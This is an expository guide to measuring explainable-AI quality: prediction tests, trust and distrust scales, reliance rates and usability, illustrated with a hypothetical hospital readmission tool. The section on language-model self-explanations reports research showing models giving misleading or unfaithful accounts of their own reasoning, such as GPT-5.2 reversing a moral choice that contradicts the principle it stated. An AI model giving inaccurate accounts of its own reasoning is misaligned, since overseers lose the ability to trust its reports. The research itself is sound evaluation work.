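Choosing the changes is difficult. If the researcher only ever alters one input, the test can't measure whether people understand how inputs combine. Random edits produce nonsensical cases, such as a patient whose tumour stage contradicts the rest of the record. And if the changed case is too different from the original, participants need facts that the explanation didn't contain. In an example Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams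 and a pea weighs one. Participants can't use this to predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, unless they know what it has learned about dollar bills. Mayne and colleagues took their changed cases from real datasets, picking records that differed from the original in at most two features. A hospital could do the same with its past patients.

Forward simulation is the better test of whether people understand the model as a whole, while counterfactual simulation comes closer to testing whether they know what drove one output. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran both tests on people in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), comparing five explanation methods on text and tabular data. They found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped with tabular data, and a method that compares each case with typical examples helped in counterfactual tests. In *Manipulating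 and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported that people predicted a model's apartment-price estimates more accurately when it used few inputs and they could see its workings.

Comprehension questions are like those on a school test. What does a long bar in display A mean? Does the tool have data on whether the patient lives alone? Would it give the same rating to an identical patient tomorrow? Such questions are suited to testing abilities that prediction tests leave out, especially recognising. Speith and colleagues note that most studies take recognising for granted, by choosing participants who already know the format or by training them in it, although lay people may be unable to read a heatmap or a correlation matrix. If patients fail a prediction test with display A, a question about the bars will show whether they could read the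 chart.

Participants can often copy the answers to comprehension questions from the display. If the display ranks the inputs, for example, "Which input mattered most for this patient?" only tests whether participants can read it. The answer key should come from the model, not the display. Questions that the display doesn't answer directly are harder to write, and open answers need a marking scheme that two people can apply with the same result.

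### The baseline, and explanations that give the answer away

Suppose clinicians who have studied display A correctly predict 72% of the tool's ratings. They might have predicted nearly as many without the display, because their medical knowledge will help them and, if the tool rates most patients as low risk, always answering "low" will also score well. The study therefore needs a group that sees the same patients and outputs with no explanation. The difference in accuracy between the groups is the simulatability gain.

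A gain of ten points means more when there were only 20 left to win than when there were 50. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest improvement that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A normalised gain of 1 means that people with the explanation predicted everything correctly, 0 means that it didn't help, and a negative value means that they did worse with it. A gain of 1 may be out of reach, because some systems give different outputs for the same input. Mayne and colleagues ran one language model, Qwen3-32B, many times on each question and calculated that even someone who always predicted its most likely answer would have reached a gain of only 0.78. A researcher who wants to know how far an explanation falls short should find this maximum first.

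Leakage can inflate scores even when a test includes a no-explanation group. It occurs when the explanation contains the answer that participants are supposed to work out. If display B says "this patient's high risk reflects three recent admissions" and the question is how the tool rated this patient, everyone will get it right. Hase and three colleagues proposed a correction in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020). They checked whether a predictor could get the output from the explanation alone. They then computed the gain separately for explanations that gave the output away and for those that didn't, and averaged the two so that leaky explanations couldn't dominate the score. The forward and counterfactual tests described above mostly avoid the problem, because participants read an explanation of one case and predict another.

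An explanation may also leak information about the task that would help someone predict any competent system. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had language models answer questions about a passage of text, then had a second model predict their answers to other questions about the same passage. Seeing Llama's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 percentage points. When the predictor used Llama's reasoning to predict different models, the average gain was still 18.2 points, so about three-quarters of the benefit came from information that wasn't specific to Llama.

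Display B could work in the same way. A sentence about the dangers of leaving hospital on many medicines may remind clinicians of a risk that any sensible readmission model would pick up. To test this, the hospital could give another group of clinicians a text from a different model that gave the patient the same rating. If this group predicts the tool's output as well as the clinicians who saw display B, then those who saw display B learned about readmission in general from its text and very little about this tool.

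### Two displays, two rankings

All the numbers in this comparison for the readmission tool are invented. Three groups of clinicians study past patients and the tool's ratings, then predict whether the tool will rate new patients as high or low risk. Afterwards, the clinicians who had a display score their understanding of the tool from 1 to 7.

| Group (invented figures) | Correct predictions | Gain | Normalised gain | Self-rated understanding |
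|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | – | – | – |
| Display A, bar chart | 72% | 12 points | 0.30 | 4.6 |
| Display B, fluent text | 62% | 2 points | 0.05 | 5.8 |

If the hospital had used only the questionnaire, it would have chosen display B. Clinicians who read the text feel they understand the tool, but they predict its ratings barely better than colleagues who saw no explanation, and a two-point difference in a small study could easily be chance. Clinicians who use display A predict the ratings clearly better, but still get more than a quarter of them wrong.

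The clinicians with display B are probably overconfident, but their rating of 5.8 out of 7 and their score of 62% are on different scales, and nobody knows what rating someone who scores 62% should give. The hospital could settle this by asking each clinician to estimate how many of her predictions were right and comparing the estimate with her score.

### When people feel that they can predict a system

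Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate explanations on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The ratings didn't predict how well participants did at anticipating the system's outputs.

One possible reason the ratings didn't match the scores is that the question was too loose. A user can feel that an explanation gives reasons without feeling able to predict the system. Schuff and colleagues set out to directly measure what they call perceived system predictability, the degree to which a user feels able to predict how a system behaves.

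The closest existing questionnaire was the subjective information processing awareness scale (SIPA) by Schrills and colleagues, which covers transparency, understandability and predictability with two statements each. Schuff and colleagues wanted a scale for predictability alone, and they divided it into three parts. Epistemic predictability is about whether a person feels she has seen enough of the system to predict it, aleatory predictability is about whether the system seems to behave consistently enough to predict, and effective predictability is her overall sense of being able to say what it will do next.

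They began with 60 candidate statements, based partly on interviews with 40 online workers. Six experts rated the statements for relevance and clarity, which cut the list to 40. Further interviews, in which people put each statement into their own words, cut it to 12. A first study with 200 participants reduced it to six, two for each part. One of the six is "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

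Participants in that first study saw a made-up system that sorted coloured shapes into class A or class B. Schuff and colleagues prepared five versions, which differed in how many examples people saw and how consistent the system was. Overall, ratings on the new scale differed greatly between the versions, though four of the ten pairwise comparisons were not significant. People's sense of predictability responded to how predictable the system was, at least when they had only the examples to judge by.

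The second study, with another 200 people, used a working classifier that labels short restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for individual words. It makes systematic mistakes, such as treating "don't" differently from "do not". The classifier uses only the word scores, so the explanations were correct by construction. Six groups of 25 used the normal system. Two groups saw no explanation, two saw a heatmap that coloured the important words, and two saw a bar chart of the same importance values. In each pair, one group could also type in their own sentences. Schuff and colleagues gave two further groups no explanation and added random noise to the word scores. Everybody studied the same 20 sentences, predicted the system's output for new ones and then filled in the questionnaires.

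The correlation between people's ratings of the system's predictability and their share of correct predictions was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who saw heatmaps felt better able to predict the system than people who saw bar charts of the same values, but the format did not affect accuracy. Noise made people's predictions worse without changing their ratings.

These null results deserve some caution, because a modest effect could have gone undetected in groups of 25 or 50. Part of the effect of noise on accuracy is also automatic, since even someone who understands the system well cannot predict a random output. Strikingly, participants apparently failed to notice the noise, even though the training examples repeated some sentences so that they could see whether the system gave the same answer twice.

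Schuff and colleagues also found that the ratings did help to predict accuracy in a statistical model that allows for curved relationships and accounts for several other variables, including trust, time taken and the SIPA score. In that model, people with higher perceived predictability made somewhat more correct predictions, and people with higher trust made fewer. The correlation of 0.05 may have been so low because people who found the system predictable also tended to trust it, and the two opposite effects cancelled out. This is a guess, but it fits the reported figures. SIPA scores correlated closely with perceived predictability (0.86) but had no significant link with accuracy.

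The hospital can't do much with this finding if it has only a questionnaire. The relationship appears after adjusting for trust and several other factors, so a clinician's rating alone doesn't show how well she understands. Schuff and colleagues also suspect that people underestimate values in bar charts. If they do, the bars may be part of the reason display A was rated lower, at 4.6. They recommend showing the unfilled part of each bar in another colour.

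They connect the missed noise to the illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported in 2002. People are confident that they know how everyday objects such as zips and toilets work, but they rate their understanding lower after trying to write out an explanation. In the restaurant study, participants had their own sense of whether a review was positive and could mistake it for knowledge of the classifier. They had no such sense to draw on with the coloured shapes. If this is right, clinicians should be especially prone to the illusion, because they have an opinion about every patient before they look at the tool. A simple precaution is to have them explain in writing how the tool reached a rating before they rate their understanding of it.

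### When the inputs are obscure

The problems so far concern the link between inputs and output, but sometimes people don't know what the inputs themselves mean. A bar labelled "Charlson index" (a score for the burden of other illnesses) is clear to many doctors but means nothing to most patients, and a better chart design won't change that.

*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces a questionnaire on which people rate a single input before anyone has built a model or an explanation. It has eight statements for numerical inputs and nine for categorical ones. Some concern what the input means and how it is measured, such as "I know what this feature measures", and the others concern whether it makes sense as a basis for the prediction. The researchers tested the questionnaire on 1,440 people, each of whom rated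 three of nine inputs from medicine, lending and hiring, including body mass index, total cholesterol and tumour stage.

It would be better to report the two sets separately, because the second includes the statement "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome." A patient may understand what a postcode is and why it predicts readmission, but think it unfair to use it. Her low rating would then count as poor understanding. Oddly, Rossberg and colleagues had earlier rejected a focus group's suggestion to ask about fairness because they considered it unrelated to understanding.

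The scale measures only perceived understanding, so the illusion of explanatory depth applies here too. It can still be useful early on. If the hospital's patients give an input low scores, the vendor can rename it, define it or look for a substitute before building display A around it. The scores have to come from the intended audience.

### Explanations that language models write about themselves

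Since 2025, several groups have tested whether self-explanations, the reasons that a language model gives for its own answers, help anyone predict the model.

The study with human participants is the most relevant to the hospital. Hong and Roth showed 28 people yes-or-no questions with answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and had them predict its answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. This is almost the same pattern as display B. Because the explanation came in the second round, part of the small gain in accuracy may have come from seeing the questions again.

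The participants' written reasons help explain this result. Participants did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question, and badly when a plausible detail distracted them. In one case, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. The type of follow-up question also mattered. When it differed from the original only in a word like "some" or "all", people were right 82% of the time with no explanation, so explanations had little room to improve their accuracy.

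Most other studies use language models as the predictors, because they can make thousands of predictions cheaply. Mayne and colleagues report the largest positive result. They asked 18 models, including the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, to classify cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and to explain their answers. Five other models then predicted what each of the 18 would say about 7,000 slightly different cases. Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, with normalised gains from 0.11 to 0.37. The gains were much larger for diabetes than for moral dilemmas.

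An average can hide bad cases. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. GPT-5.2, for example, had to say whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

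Mayne and colleagues also ran the borrowed-explanation control, replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. This lowered the predictors' normalised gain by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. It may be, but the borrowed explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of the benefit didn't come from self-knowledge.

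Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Would this change your answer?*. They looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and found its causes by editing the prompt and running the model again. In one case Gemma, a Google model, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. They then asked a predictor model which edits would change the behaviour. It did no better with tools that translate the target model's internal activity into words than it did by reading the conversation alone. The tools often identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

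Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write explanations of their own behaviour. These explanations helped weak predictors, but their confident, specific statements were often wrong and misled strong predictors. In a test of privileged knowledge, a model trained to predict itself did no better than a different model trained on the same data. This doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues, who used other models and a much more clearly defined task, but it makes the case for self-knowledge look fragile.

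How much an explanation helps depends heavily on the questions in the test. Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning that lets a predictor anticipate their answers. The training raised the score by 35 points when the test was whether a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, had swayed the model, but it raised accuracy by 2 points on general follow-up questions. A vendor's claim that its explanations make a model predictable is therefore hard to judge without the list of test cases.

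In their later paper, Hong and Roth took the most influential sentence in a passage and presented it to the predictor in a fixed template, "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". This raised exact-match accuracy by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model. When another language model rewrote the same kind of evidence as one smooth sentence, the gain fell to about 2 points. The smoother prose evidently didn't help, and it may even have done harm by removing detail, since the rewriting model had instructions to be concise. A vendor who turns display A's weights into display B's text should check what was lost.

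All of these figures except those from the 28 participants measure what language models can do with an explanation, and it isn't safe to assume they apply to people. In the study that tested both, model predictors gained about 15 to 30 points from explanations, while people gained two. On the questions both answered, the model's yes-or-no predictions matched the human ones only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model predictor may be good enough to weed out useless explanations during development, but the hospital will have to test clinicians to find out whether they understand the readmission tool.

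## Measuring trust and reliance

A clinician who understands the readmission tool still has to decide whether to follow it for each patient. The hospital could ask its clinicians how much they trust the tool, but a high score is good only if the tool is trustworthy. Clinicians also may not act the way their answers suggest.

### Trust that a system deserves

Trust is an attitude, so researchers have to ask people about it, whereas reliance is behaviour they can observe. Trustworthiness is the system's capacity to do what people trust it to do. To establish whether a predictive tool is trustworthy, a hospital has to compare the tool's predictions with what happened to the patients, rather than study the clinicians who use it.

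Researchers studied these distinctions before the current interest in AI, mostly for automated machinery. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gave the definition of trust that most AI researchers now use. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully, which is the usual situation for a clinician with a ward full of patients. They describe two ways reliance can go wrong. Misuse is relying on a system where its assumptions don't hold, such as accepting a low-risk rating for a kind of patient on whom the developers never tested the tool. Disuse is rejecting a system that could have helped.

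Researchers call people's trust calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. (Calibration of predicted risks is a different concept.) If the readmission tool is poor, calibrated trust in it is low.

Calibration is hard to measure directly because trust and trustworthiness have no common scale. Nobody knows what trust rating a tool deserves if it is right about 80% of patients. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by looking at what causes the trust. It defines trust as warranted if it results from the system's trustworthiness, so that a change in the system's real capability would change the trust. The paper gives the example of a developer with a large budget, who can afford both an accurate model and an attractive interface. Users who trust the system because of the interface have unwarranted trust, even though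 the model is accurate, because they would trust it just as much if the model got worse.

Jacovi and colleagues outline an experiment that follows from this definition. Researchers measure trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. The hospital could show one group of clinicians the readmission tool's real predictions for past patients and another group a deliberately degraded set, both with display B. If the two groups report equal trust after learning how the patients fared, their trust comes from something other than the quality of the predictions. The clinicians need to see the outcomes because people can easily miss a fault, as they did in the restaurant-review experiment.

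A trust question should also specify what people are trusting the system to do, which Jacovi and colleagues call the contract. A clinician might trust the readmission tool to pick out frail elderly patients but not to treat ethnic groups equally, and she can't express that difference by answering "Do you trust the tool?" Jacovi and colleagues also hold that ratings don't measure trust if participants are already sure of the answer or if a mistake has no consequences for them.

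Many studies would struggle to meet these conditions. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), 15 people played a loan-approval game with two AI systems, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Trust averaged 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation and 4.22 with an interactive one. However, each of the four explanation groups had only three or four people, and the loans were imaginary. The averages also combine both systems, so they can't show whether people trusted the more accurate one more.

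### The Jian scale

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the questionnaire that researchers now use most often to measure trust in AI, though they designed it for automated systems in general. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Jian and colleagues found correlations of about −0.95 between ratings of trust and distrust, and concluded that the two were opposite ends of a single scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the answers to the distrust statements, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all 12 into one trust score.

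*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this is sound for AI. The researchers recruited 1,500 people online and analysed answers from the 1,485 left after data cleaning, all US residents. Each participant watched two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, with the AI behaving well in one and badly in the other. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants filled in the scale, with "AI" in place of "system".

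The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether a proposed set of hidden qualities, or factors, can account for the pattern in people's answers. If one factor running from distrust to trust lies behind all 12 answers, the answers should correlate with one another in a particular way. The analysis compares the correlations the model implies with the real ones, and several indices summarise the mismatch. SRMR is roughly the average gap between the two sets of correlations. RMSEA also measures the mismatch but adjusts for the model's complexity, because a complicated model can fit almost anything. For both, 0 is a perfect fit. CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which the statements are unrelated, and its best value is 1.

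| Index | Desired value | One factor | Two factors (trust, distrust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR | .08 or less | .085 | .051 |
| CFI | .95 or more | .887 | .952 |

The one-factor model misses every fit target. The two-factor model fits clearly better, but its RMSEA is still well above the target, so the answers contain some pattern that trust and distrust don't account for. Scharowski and colleagues recommend the two-factor version and advise strongly against a single overall score.

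Other results support treating trust and distrust as separate. The correlation between the trust and distrust scores was −0.70, which is strong but far from −0.95. Positive feelings such as enthusiasm correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, those two correlations should be about the same size.

Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire's wording could also explain why it appears to measure two things. All the trust statements are positive and all the distrust statements are negative, and people sometimes misread negative statements or answer them carelessly, which alone can produce this result. The researchers reply that psychologists have theoretical reasons for separating trust from distrust. That is fair, but it means the statistics don't settle whether the two are separate.

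The hospital should still keep the scores apart, because it loses nothing and a single score can hide important differences between clinicians. In an invented example, a new clinician who has hardly used the readmission tool averages 2.0 on the trust statements and 1.0 on the distrust statements. An experienced colleague, who relies on the tool for some patients and has learned to double-check it for others, averages 5.0 and 5.2. Reversing the distrust answers and averaging all 12 gives both clinicians a score of 4.1. The new clinician needs experience with the tool, while the experienced one may already have well-calibrated trust. Scharowski and colleagues give a similar example of someone who has good reason to trust a chatbot with poems and to distrust its scientific references.

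The validation does not show how well the scale would work for the hospital's comparison. Trust averaged 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and trust in the cars differed almost as much. But the bad chatbot got the colour of the sky wrong, and a scale that detects a difference that large may not detect the difference between two displays of the same prediction. Participants also watched the AI without using it.

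### Do explanations raise trust?

Explainable AI is often justified on the grounds that explanations make people trust a system more. Atf and Lewis (2025) examined this in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. They searched three databases for work published between 2017 and 2024 and kept 90 of the 1,305 results. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.20, which they call moderate in the abstract but weak in the results section. It is weak by the scale they use. Squaring the correlation gives 0.04, so differences in explainability are associated with only about 4% of the variation in trust.

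The pooled correlation's narrow 95% confidence interval, from 0.174 to 0.218, describes the average over all the studies, but their results varied widely. I², the share of the variation between results that chance can't explain, was 78%. The spread that Atf and Lewis report implies that the true correlation in a particular setting could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to nearly 0.4. A hospital that adds an explanation to its tool might therefore see a noticeable rise in trust or none.

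A more basic problem is that the studies didn't measure the same two things. Some explained models with methods such as SHAP and LIME, while others used models simple enough to read directly, and the explanations ranged from interactive charts to written narratives. Atf and Lewis count 60 studies that measured trust with surveys and questionnaires and 30 that used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. If one study relates a SHAP chart to answers on the Jian scale and another relates a written explanation to what people say in interviews, the average of their correlations doesn't describe either study.

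The correlation also doesn't show whether the trust was deserved. If half of the systems in the 90 studies were unreliable, good explanations would have lowered trust in those and raised it in the rest, and the pooled correlation could be close to zero. So the size of the correlation can't be used to measure how good explanations are.

### Watching what people do

Researchers have to observe reliance directly, because people's own reports of it are only a rough guide. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how much they relied on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. Participants who said they relied on the system more also used its explanations somewhat more often, while those who used the underlying evidence reported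 relying on the system less.

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the system's. It overstates reliance, because a clinician who on her own reaches the same conclusion as the tool hasn't relied on it. To avoid this, most researchers have participants decide first without the system, show them its advice, and let them change their minds. They can then calculate the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer.

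The switch rate suits choices such as high or low risk. When people estimate a number, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A clinician estimates a patient's risk of readmission at 20%, sees the tool's estimate of 40%, and settles on 35%. Her weight of advice is 0.75, which is her 15-point shift divided by the 20-point gap between her first estimate and the tool's. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The value is negative if she moves away from the tool's estimate and above 1 if she overshoots it. The measure becomes erratic when the first estimate is already close to the advice. If she had started at 39% and ended at 42%, her weight of advice would be 3, although she barely changed her estimate. Researchers often exclude such cases.

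In a delegation task, participants decide whether to handle each case themselves or hand it to the system, usually before they know the system's answer. This resembles workplaces where nobody reviews every output. It also tests whether people know which cases the system handles well. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right half the time overall but does better on some kinds of case, and an explanation could reveal which ones. People who understood the explanation would delegate those cases and handle the rest themselves. However, someone who is tired or busy may delegate a case without trusting the system.

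Betting gives participants something to lose. Clinicians might receive ten tokens for each patient and stake as many as they like on the tool's rating being right, doubling their stake if it is and losing it if it isn't. But the size of the stake doesn't measure trust alone. A clinician who cares only about her average winnings should stake all ten tokens if she thinks the tool is more likely right than wrong, and none if she thinks the opposite, so a stake of five reflects caution about losing as well as doubt about the tool. Comparing the same person's bets on different systems reduces this problem, since her attitude to risk is probably much the same each time.

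None of these measures account for whether the system was right. A clinician who always switches to the tool's answer has a perfect switch rate but is no longer checking anything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) therefore separates such measures from measures of appropriate reliance, which require the researcher to know the correct answer to every case.

### Two rates for appropriate reliance

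Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the correct answer when they start out wrong and get correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they start out right and get wrong advice. Each rate is a proportion from 0 to 1, and someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both.

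They leave out cases where the person and the system agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether a person who keeps her answer was relying on herself or on the system. Other researchers count these cases. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the two rates or something close to them, and another ten used an older approach based mainly on whether the final decision was right. Under the older approach, a clinician who was wrong to begin with and got the same wrong answer from the tool counts as having over-relied on it, even though the tool didn't change her mind. Two studies can therefore report quite different levels of over-reliance from identical behaviour.

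Suppose the hospital's clinicians rate past patients as high or low risk, see the tool's rating with one of the displays, and then give a final rating. The figures are invented.

| Measure (invented figures) | Display A, bar chart | Display B, fluent text |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating, 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Wrong at first, adopted correct advice | 70% | 85% |
| Right at first, kept their answer against wrong advice | 65% | 35% |

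Display B gets the higher trust rating. If the advice were correct in half of these disagreements for each group, clinicians would also switch more often with display B, in 75% of cases compared with 52.5% for display A. A vendor could present both results as evidence that the text works.

Clinicians with display A adopt the tool's answer 70% of the time when it is right and 35% of the time when it is wrong, so they are twice as likely to follow good advice as bad. With display B, the figures are 85% and 65%. The text in display B makes clinicians more willing to follow the tool overall, but worse at noticing when it is wrong.

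This doesn't prove that display A leads to better decisions. For every 100 disagreements in which the tool is right, clinicians using display B correct 15 more wrong answers than those using display A. For every 100 in which the tool is wrong, they abandon 30 more right answers. If the tool were right more than twice as often as it was wrong in these disagreements, clinicians would get more answers right with display B. The hospital would also have to consider how much harm each kind of mistake does. But clinicians who follow the tool this readily offer little protection against its errors, and that protection is a large part of the reason for having them check it.

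The pattern for display B is realistic. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long text explanations that sound plausible without checking whether they are accurate or logical. Explanations that aren't text can have the same effect. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise; the fall in self-reliance, for instance, could have been anywhere from 1% to nearly 25%.

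Schemmer and colleagues found a more favourable pattern in their own experiment. They had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier that was normally 86% accurate. To get enough cases of wrong advice to study, they chose 16 reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Half of the participants also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that had influenced the classifier. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without explanations and 38.9% with them, while relative self-reliance was 71.9% without and 69.5% with. Trust hardly differed, at 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so the trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in AI reliance.

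They interpret the result as an improvement in reliance, since people accepted more good advice without accepting significantly more bad advice. They may be right, but the rise in AI reliance was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the study could have missed a real fall of a few points in self-reliance. Each participant probably had only about four cases that counted towards each rate, because the rest were cases of agreement. The hospital would face the same difficulty, because useful disagreements will be rare if the tool and the clinicians are both usually right. It therefore has to select past patients for whom the tool was wrong.

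Such a selection may make clinicians more suspicious than they would be on the ward, because they meet wrong advice in half the cases. Asking for a first answer may also change how people behave. A clinician who has just answered "low risk" may be reluctant to change her answer, whereas on the ward she might see the tool's rating before she has formed an opinion.

An overall reliance score can also improve slightly without anyone getting better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations made people slightly more inclined to follow the advice, with no sign that this depended on whether the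 advice was right.

### When the advice is a number

The two rates can be calculated only when advice is classed as right or wrong. If the tool gives a patient a 40% risk, or a model estimates a pregnancy at 30 weeks when the true figure is 29, the researcher would have to decide how large an error makes the estimate wrong. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a 2025 clinical study from Oxford, avoid setting this threshold by checking whether the model's estimate is closer to the truth than the clinician's own first estimate. The clinician under-relies if she fails to move towards a better estimate, and over-relies if she moves towards a worse one. Otherwise, her reliance is appropriate.

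Nicolson and colleagues point out that this definition is based on behaviour, not results. The two can conflict. Suppose a fetus is 30 weeks old, the clinician first estimates 28 weeks, and the model estimates 33. The model is further off than she is. If she compromises on 30, she is exactly right but still counts as over-relying. Under this definition, moving her estimate by one day also counts the same as fully adopting the model's. The weight of advice measures the size of the move, so it makes sense to report both measures, as Nicolson and colleagues did.

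Ten clinicians took part, nine of them sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans. They estimated the age of the fetus from 65 images of the head, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of images from the model's training data. Sonographers normally take measurements to work out the age, so judging it by eye was unfamiliar to all of them.

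The explanations made no significant difference to trust, distrust or reliance. The average weight of advice was 0.65 without them and 0.71 with them, and appropriate reliance went from 65.8% to 69.2%. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell slightly, from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1. With ten people, the study could detect only a large effect, so it doesn't rule out a modest one in either direction.

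The differences between individuals were much larger than the average changes. One clinician's estimates fell within the model's suggested range 49% of the time before the explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's dropped from 97% to 69%. In their comments, one clinician wrote that seeing where the model was looking had improved their trust and understanding, another found the explanations "very confusing", and a third felt that proof of the algorithm's accuracy would be explanation enough. Nothing the researchers had recorded beforehand, including age, clinical experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would do better with the explanations. The hospital therefore can't tell from its staff records which clinicians will follow the readmission tool too readily, and it should look at each clinician's results as well as the average.

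## Measuring usability and usefulness

A busy clinician may skip an explanation that takes too long to read, even if she would have understood and trusted it. The hospital can get a rough measure of usability from a ten-question form, but it has to run an experiment to find out whether the explanation is useful, meaning that it improves clinicians' decisions.

### Effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction

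ISO divides usability into effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, all of which depend on the user's goal. For example, a clinician who opens display A or B might want to know which inputs drove this patient's rating, so that she can check them against the record.

Effectiveness includes accuracy and completeness. A clinician's answer is inaccurate if it names an input that the model barely used, and incomplete if it identifies the recent admissions but misses the long medication list. When the goal is to understand something, measuring effectiveness means testing understanding, so the hospital can reuse questions from its comprehension and prediction tests.

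Efficiency relates results to the resources people use to achieve them, such as time, effort and money, so the hospital should report reading times together with the share of clinicians who reached the goal. It should also time people more than once. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular health professionals praised SHAP bar charts for giving a quick overview, but several found the axis labels and units unclear at first. "I don't know what a SHAP value is", one of them said. A brief explanation cleared this up, so a clinician's reading time when she first sees display A may be a poor guide to her reading time after she has used it for many patients.

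Satisfaction covers people's physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the system. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire.

### The System Usability Scale

John Brooke wrote the System Usability Scale (SUS) in 1986 at Digital Equipment Corporation. It has ten statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable to the system and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable. Researchers subtract 1 from each odd-numbered answer, subtract each even-numbered answer from 5, add up the results and multiply the sum by 2.5. The final score ranges from 0 to 100.

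Here is how one clinician might rate the readmission tool with display B. Her answers are invented, and the statements are shortened.

| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it frequently | 4 | 3 |
| 2. Unnecessarily complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. Easy to use | 5 | 4 |
| 4. Would need technical support | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Functions well integrated | 4 | 3 |
| 6. Too much inconsistency | 2 | 3 |
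| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8. Cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9. Felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
| 10. Had to learn a lot first | 2 | 3 |

Her points add up to 33, which gives a score of 82.5.

Across all the hospital's clinicians, the tool averages 66 with display A and 81 with display B (also invented). These scores are not percentages, and *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) advises comparing a score with those of other products. It puts the average at 68. Display A's score is therefore slightly below average, while display B's would be in roughly the top tenth of products in industrial usability studies.

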